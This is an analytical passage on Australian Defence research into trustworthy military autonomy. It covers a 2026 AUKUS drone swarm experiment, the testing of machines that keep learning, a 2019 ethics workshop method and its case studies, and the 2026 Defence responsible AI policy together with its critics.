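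The Army Warfighting Experiment, held on Salisbury Plain in England in March 2026, focused more on operators. Australian, British and American soldiers received areas to search and launched as many as six drones at a time, up from two in earlier exercises. The software divided each area among the drones and sent images back to the soldiers. DSTG engineers worked alongside them to evaluate the swarm's behaviour and improve target recognition. The three countries also had to agree on rules for what a swarm may do before it acts, according to the British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026). The experiment ended with assessed missions that tested "operator effectiveness and technical limits", but the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026) gives no scores.

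During the experiment, the teams refined the AI models as soldiers identified and confirmed targets. Hing-Wah Kwok of DSTG called the ability to retrain models in the field and exchange them with allies "a real force multiplier". Retraining also makes assurance harder, because the model in use at the end of an experiment may differ from the one engineers tested at the start.

### Testing machines that learn

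Engineers commonly check changed software with regression testing, which means repeating old tests to confirm that the software still gives the right answers. The Defence Science and Technology Group considers this unsuitable for systems designed to learn, because they may respond differently to identical inputs. A new answer may be an improvement, and correct answers to the old tests show little about what else has changed. For example, a drone that soldiers have retrained to find trucks under trees could still pass every test in open country but have started to mistake sheds for trucks.

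DSTG uses the term "verifiable autonomy" for research meant to ensure that autonomous technology works effectively and as expected. This is more a goal than a method, whereas "machine education" is more of a method. Engineers design a curriculum, assess the machine's competence and then let it improve on the job, much as a new driver does after getting a licence.

DSTG's Robert Hunjet helped to develop the idea. Abbass, Elsawah and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Education*, define a curriculum as:

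C = (T, K, S, G, Y)

Abbass and colleagues describe the teaching of a machine student (T) in terms of its task (K), the skills it needs (S), measurable goals (G) and a syllabus (Y). The syllabus contains lessons, a lesson plan, and assessments during and at the end of learning. They argue that these assessments must be mathematically and logically verifiable if people are to trust the result. Their only case study uses invented data about swarms. Two small neural networks each learn one rule relating time and distance, and a further lesson combines them. Engineers can then connect each part of the system with something it was taught, but the two rules are much simpler than a military task.

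Gee and Abbass (2019), in *Transparent Machine Education of Neural Networks for Swarm Shepherding Using Curriculum Design*, trained a simulated sheepdog to herd 50 to 200 sheep across a field without obstacles. One neural network learned to collect strays and another to drive the herd. This dog succeeded in 32% of 100 test runs, compared with 7% for a second dog that learned the whole task at once. The first dog had an advantage because the researchers gave it a rule for switching between collecting and driving, which the second had to learn. A third dog, trained on the whole task with about twice as much data as the second, succeeded in 22% of runs, which was not significantly worse than the first.

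Gee and Abbass counted a dog trained with the curriculum as passing if it did better than one trained without it. By that standard, a dog could fail two trials out of three and still pass, as long as the other dog did worse.

A competency test with a fixed standard could show that a machine has certain skills under stated conditions, and testing each skill separately could show which are missing. The number of runs limits how reliable the machine can be shown to be. If it succeeds in all of 100 independent runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. Applying this result to service also assumes that the test conditions match those in service and that the machine does not change after the test.

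The second assumption is the difficult one, because machine education is supposed to allow further learning. New training can damage a neural network's older skills, which rarely happens with human drivers. A machine's licence would therefore have to lapse whenever someone retrained it, which could have happened several times in three weeks on Salisbury Plain. A licence would also not show whether operators rely on the machine appropriately.

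### The 2024 workshop on trustworthy autonomy

In June 2024 the Australian National University and DSTG held a workshop for people from Defence, industry and universities on putting theories of trustworthy autonomy into practice. Assaad's *Trustworthy Autonomy and AI in Safety-Critical Domains* summarises the participants' opinions. One problem was a lack of incentives, because the law requires developers to assure the safety of safety-critical systems but not their trustworthiness. Assaad points to Australia's voluntary crash ratings for cars, which improved safety by making manufacturers compete for good scores.

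The workshop produced four recommendations. Researchers and developers should agree on what "trust" means in each context, and should classify autonomous and AI systems by what they can and cannot do in that context. Better general education about these capabilities and limits should help people calibrate their trust. Finally, people from different disciplines and the groups affected should design the resulting measures together.

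The classification would be most useful for a competency test, because examiners need to know which abilities a machine should have. The working definition of trust, "confidence in the reliability of a system" in its intended use, is less helpful because it covers the system's overall reliability, not its individual recommendations. The recommendations also do not specify who should do this work or how much evidence is needed to put a system into service.

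## From the 2019 ethics workshop to the 2026 AI policy

In 2019, five years before the workshop on trustworthy autonomy, DSTG held a larger workshop on ethics with the Cooperative Research Centre and Plan Jericho, the Air Force's innovation programme. From 30 July to 1 August, 104 people from 45 organisations met in Canberra to develop a practical way to handle ethical risks in Defence's AI projects. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Devitt, Gan and colleagues, 2020) describes the workshop and the resulting method.

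### How the workshop chose its topics

Participants sat at eight tables, most of which were assigned a military use of AI, such as applying force, logistics or managing personnel. They used an online platform to write ethical "hypotheses", simple statements that a reasonable person could accept or reject. They also posted evidence for and against each hypothesis, rated one another's evidence and voted. Only 56 of the 104 participants used the platform. They added 84 hypotheses and 227 pieces of evidence, and cast 964 votes.

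A hypothesis had to pass four tests to be selected:

- More than 80% of the people who voted on it agreed with it.
- Its "weight of evidence" score was above 7. Supporting evidence raised the score, refuting evidence lowered it, and the quality of the evidence also counted.
- It had at least three pieces of evidence.
- At least 12 people had contributed.

If 12 people voted, at least 10 had to agree. A hypothesis with strong evidence on both sides would score close to zero and drop out, however much the disagreement mattered. The procedure could therefore identify things that most participants wanted developers to think about, but it tended to discard hard ethical questions. Devitt and colleagues left the rejected hypotheses for later study.

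They also called the data "patchy". Hypotheses received an average of 2.7 pieces of evidence and 11.5 votes each, so a few more participants might have changed the selection. The evidence ranged from Wikipedia articles to peer-reviewed papers. Before the workshop, the organisers adapted hypotheses from ethics guidelines by the IEEE, an engineers' association, and put them on the platform. They later used the same guidelines to help organise the results, so the results were bound to agree with the guidelines to some extent.

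Kate Devitt, one of the paper's authors, had a commercial interest in the platform. Queensland University of Technology owned the intellectual property, but Devitt had led the design and was chief executive of the company licensed to use it. Devitt declared this to DSTG and the participants, and the organisers used the platform free of charge. The disclosure was thorough, but it is not evidence that the scoring was a good way to choose ethical topics.

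### Five facets and three tools

After consulting others in Defence, Devitt and colleagues arranged the results into 20 topics under five "facets", each with a question for developers:

| Facet | Question | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Who answers for what the AI does? | Command, education |
| Governance | How do people keep control of it? | Confidence, effectiveness, human factors, integration, resilience, scope, transparency |
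| Trust | What would justify trusting it? | Authority pathway, data subjects, misuse and risks, safety, sovereign capability, supply chain, test and evaluation |
| Law | How can Defence stay within the law when using it? | De-escalation, protected symbols and surrender |
| Traceability | What record is there of its actions? | Accountability, explainability |

Software that classifies objects often assigns a probability to each class it was trained on, and the probabilities add up to 100%. If it was trained only on tanks and trucks, it may report high confidence that an ambulance is a truck. Devitt and colleagues wanted such software to also report whether an object belongs to any of those classes.

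On transparency, they cite a 2020 review by Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft to warn that too much information can make operators perform worse. The citation links DSTG's transparency research to its ethics work.

The workshop's organisers then developed three tools. The first is a checklist for developers, who describe the military context, the decisions the AI supports, how it works with its operators and their own plans to prevent misuse. They also name the ethical framework they are using, bring in experts and test the system.

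The second tool is a risk matrix with a row for each project activity. Each row lists the ethical issue, level of risk, planned action, timeline, expected outcome, person responsible and current status.

The third, for larger programmes with greater ethical risk, is a Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan (LEAPP). In it, a contractor explains how it will meet legal and ethical requirements, test for them and supervise its subcontractors. The plan would also inform any Article 36 review, the legal review of new weapons required by Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions.

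The risk matrix has a serious flaw because it rates the risk to the project's objectives if nobody deals with the ethical issue, rather than the risk to people. In the completed example, algorithmic bias is a "High" risk, and the benefit of reducing it is "stakeholder buy-in". A popular project that finishes on time could still endanger civilians. Devitt and colleagues also don't specify how much risk should trigger a LEAPP. The tools were still under internal review, and the report carries a disclaimer that it is not an official position of Defence.

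### Two case studies

Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan (2022) made the first formal application in *Case Study*. They examined a hypothetical successor to AIM, the control software from Autonomous Warrior 2018. The new version would monitor the operator's workload and take over tasks when necessary. Dianna Gaetjens, on secondment from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, had about eight weeks to read documents, interview DSTG experts, watch a demonstration of AIM and consider the system under each of the 20 topics. The work produced recommendations and seven scenarios in which something goes wrong.

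In one scenario, a drone detects suspicious activity in a building that commanders want cleared. A ground robot goes in and finds toys and children's books but no people. The system infers that the occupants are probably children but gives no confidence rating. Soldiers outside think the occupants are enemy fighters but are not sure. The commander, who has little experience with such systems, assumes the system is right and orders tear gas. The occupants turn out to be fighters and, as they leave, cause casualties among the soldiers.

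To deal with this risk, Gaetjens and colleagues suggest adding confidence measures for some of the system's decisions. They call for research on which measures would help, when to show them and what training people would need, but they did not design a measure or test the scenario with operators. The risk matrix would have required a timeline and a person responsible, but the case study used only parts of the checklist.

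The recommendation is also poorly supported. The workshop participants had considered *whether* AI advice should come with a confidence level, but the case study cites the earlier report for the claim that it should. In the Perth experiments, accurate confidence labels did not improve overall performance. An explanation might have helped the commander more than a number, because anyone who knew that the system had seen toys and books but no people would have known how weak its evidence was.

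The case study shows that one person can use the method to find plausible hazards in a short time, but nobody assessed the same system without the method, so it is unclear whether engineers would have missed those hazards otherwise. Devitt co-wrote both the method and this first test of it. Gaetjens and colleagues judged the method "comprehensive and effective", but found that it lacked definitions, did not clearly connect the facets to the tools and treated accountability mainly as record-keeping. They wanted a quick way to rank the 20 topics so that a team could concentrate on the most relevant.

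The second case concerned a real product, Athena AI, which identifies hospitals, protected symbols and other things soldiers must not attack. Devitt and colleagues had discussed software of this kind, including the danger that an enemy might fake protected symbols to fool it. They list Athena AI's developer, Cyborg Dynamics Engineering, among the organisations at the 2019 workshop.

Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues described the project in a short reflective article in 2022, drawing lessons from including ethics throughout development instead of adding it at the end. The article is good evidence that a small company can work this way. But Bornstein ran the company, and two other co-authors, Devitt and Jason Scholz, had helped write the method. Lessons drawn by the people involved cannot show that the software makes fewer mistakes as a result. That would require its error rates, including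 on buildings with damaged, hidden or fake markings.

### The 2026 policy

Defence had no published policy of its own on responsible AI until March 2026. The Australian Government's general policy, in force since September 2024, excluded Defence and the intelligence agencies, according to The Conversation's *Australia's new military AI policy comes at a crucial time* (2026). Cyber Daily's *ADF outlines its AI responsibilities as it weighs up benefits* (2026) reported the release of the new policy on 19 March.

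The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025) covers AI from research to decommissioning, so its three requirements also apply to DSTG's own experiments.

The first is lawfulness under both Australian and international law. Staff working on AI in a weapon system must seek legal advice as early as possible on whether it needs an Article 36 review and at what stage.

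The second is adherence to five principles:

- **Accountable:** people exercise informed judgement and care, and every outcome is attributable to an identifiable official.
- **Bias and harm mitigation:** the design allows people to detect and correct unintended bias and harm that they could reasonably anticipate.
- **Explainable:** people can trace how inputs relate to outputs, and the technology allows for meaningful interaction between human and machine.
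- **Human-centric:** people consider the technology's likely and potential effects on humans.
- **Reliable and secure:** the technology performs reliably in well-defined uses, resists interference and has provisions for failure.

The third requirement is controls in proportion to the risk, such as testing, training, reporting and reviews after incidents.

An Accountable Officer is responsible for each AI capability at its current stage. When the capability moves from acquisition into service, for example, accountability passes to another officer, and the two must document the transfer. The first officer must also record and accept the technology's risks, limitations and controls, and explain them to the second. Officers can delegate authority but not their accountability, and other officials remain accountable for their contributions.

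The Accountable Officer must also ensure that an appropriate "control model", an arrangement for how people and AI interact, is in place. The Australian Department of Defence gives direct human oversight, human-machine teaming and machine-machine teaming as examples. DSTG had by then studied human-machine teaming for a decade, but the policy lists it as just one of these examples. The officer has to consider the technology's purpose, capabilities and limits, but the policy gives no test for deciding when teaming is suitable. Users must receive training and support that match the risk, but the policy does not require anyone to measure how often they accept bad advice or reject good advice.

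The policy and the earlier report compare as follows:

| Matter | Devitt and colleagues | Australian Department of Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Views from a workshop | Requirements for Defence |
| Responsibility | An open question, from the programmer to the commander | An Accountable Officer at each stage |
| Law | Topics on protected symbols, surrender and de-escalation, with Article 36 under testing | Compliance with all applicable law, with early advice on Article 36 |
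| Explanation | The right amount depends on the user, and too much can do harm | Traceable inputs and outputs, with no guidance on the amount |
| Confidence | A topic for further research | No specific requirement |
| Testing | Simulations, limited live trials and adversarial scenarios | "Robust" testing, with no method |
| Documents | Checklist, risk matrix and LEAPP | Records of risks, limitations and controls at each handover |

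The policy is much firmer than the report about who is accountable, but the report gives developers more practical guidance. The policy partly provides the accountability framework that the first case study urged Defence to create. Gaetjens and colleagues asked which decisions a machine may make alone, and how much people must know about a recommendation before it is fair to hold them accountable for approving it. Defence has decided that an official will always be accountable, but the policy does not settle either question.

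### Did the workshop influence the policy?

Devitt and colleagues wrote that their report would support the development of Defence policy. The Australian Army Research Centre article *Overcoming Challenges for Strategic Advantage* was also intended to inform policy on AI in land operations.

The Australian Department of Defence states that the policy's principles draw on the government's 2024 AI policy and the 2019 national AI ethics framework. The policy's list of related documents adds the Defence data strategy, a voluntary safety standard, the Australian Signals Directorate's ethics framework and three international statements on military AI, but does not include the DSTG report.

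The similarities between the report and the policy are weak evidence of influence because they share sources. Devitt and colleagues compared their facets with the same national ethics principles. They also reproduced Australia's nine-stage "system of control" for weapons, which Defence had presented in Geneva in 2019. Its last stage is "After-Action Evaluation", a phrase that reappears in the policy's section on controls. Defence could have taken the phrase from its own Geneva paper rather than from the DSTG report.

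Australia's five principles most closely match those the UK Ministry of Defence adopted in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), which are human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The two sets cover almost the same topics, and one principle has the same name in both. None of DSTG's five facets is about bias, which the report discusses mainly under supply chains. An article in The Conversation also concluded that Australia had drawn on its closest allies' policies.

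In *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security and Defence* (2021), Devitt and the lawyer Damian Copeland wrote that Australia had not adopted an AI governance framework specifically for Defence. They described the DSTG report as a source of practical tools and argued for a policy. Devitt, an author of the DSTG method, was therefore calling for a policy well before one appeared. This does not show that the argument influenced the policy's writers.

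Defence set up an AI centre in July 2024 to coordinate its adoption of the technology, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Supporting decision advantage with the Defence AI Centre*. By December, InnovationAus (2024) had reported that the centre would follow a different responsible AI policy from the rest of the public service. The centre's drafting papers could show whether the DSTG report influenced the policy, as could an Army, Navy or Air Force autonomy strategy that used the report and then fed into the policy.

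The workshop could plausibly have influenced the 2026 policy indirectly, but direct influence is so far unproven. DSTG staff may have advised on drafts, and the report probably made its vocabulary more familiar inside Defence. But the policy could have taken much the same form without the workshop, since Defence could already draw on the national principles, its allies' policies and its treaty obligations.

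### The critics and Defence's answer

A week after the release, an article in The Conversation called the policy "thin on implementation". It found little on how the services would carry out the requirements and no detail on how Defence would test military AI, which can behave unpredictably in the field. Britain had appointed responsible AI officers across its Ministry of Defence and published a progress report. The article praised Australia's commitment to legal reviews of AI in weapons, which few states have matched.

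The Army's professional development site, The Cove, published a more practical criticism. In the article's scenario, a commander has 90 seconds to decide whether to strike a target that an ally's software has recommended with a confidence of 0.94, and does not know whether to apply the ally's standard or Australia's. According to the article, the policy sets out the right principles, but published Australian doctrine does not yet turn them into a standard for this decision. The article suggests that the operator read out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model used and the origin of the data, and that the commander acknowledge each one before authorising a strike.

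The article also recommends that updating, retraining or replacing a model should automatically trigger a new Article 36 review. The policy allows for reviews throughout a technology's life but does not make retraining a trigger. This gap is significant because engineers can now retrain a model during an exercise, as they did on Salisbury Plain.

Others worry that the policy will hold back useful technology. The Strategist's *Australian Defence AI policy risks writing modern EW out of the force* (2026) points to a 2025 exercise in Estonia in which about 10 drone operators put two NATO battalions out of action in half a day. It argues that AI-enabled electronic warfare could have detected and disrupted the drones. This concern is reasonable, because software that adapts to unfamiliar signals may be hard to reconcile with "well-defined use cases". However, proportionate controls can allow such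 software, since jamming a drone's radio link usually carries less risk than choosing a human target. More detailed guidance could also help by telling developers what evidence an adaptive system needs.

The Strategist's *The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it* supports adopting AI but expresses doubt that governance can keep pace. It recommends that Australia publicly rule out automating certain decisions, which the policy does not do.

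Defence officials have partly answered these critics, though not in direct reply. Veñegas's *From hardware to algorithms* summarises an August 2026 interview with Paul Robards, Defence's chief data integration officer, and Andrew Seedhouse, who leads DSTG's work on space, intelligence and cyber. They described AI as an aid to officers, who remain personally accountable, and said people can trace its recommendations to the source data. Experimental systems run on test ranges with physical limits on what they can do. Software for wider use stays isolated from other systems until Defence has checked it.

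This is more detail on testing than the policy gives, but it covers where Defence tests AI without defining what counts as a pass. In separate comments to Defence Connect, Seedhouse said a decision aid must be able to explain why it rates a choice as good, and warned that large language models will always give an answer, even one too unlikely to be right to act on. As written, the policy seems to let an Accountable Officer put such a model into service even if it doesn't display its confidence, provided the officer has documented the limitation, accepted the risk and trained the users.
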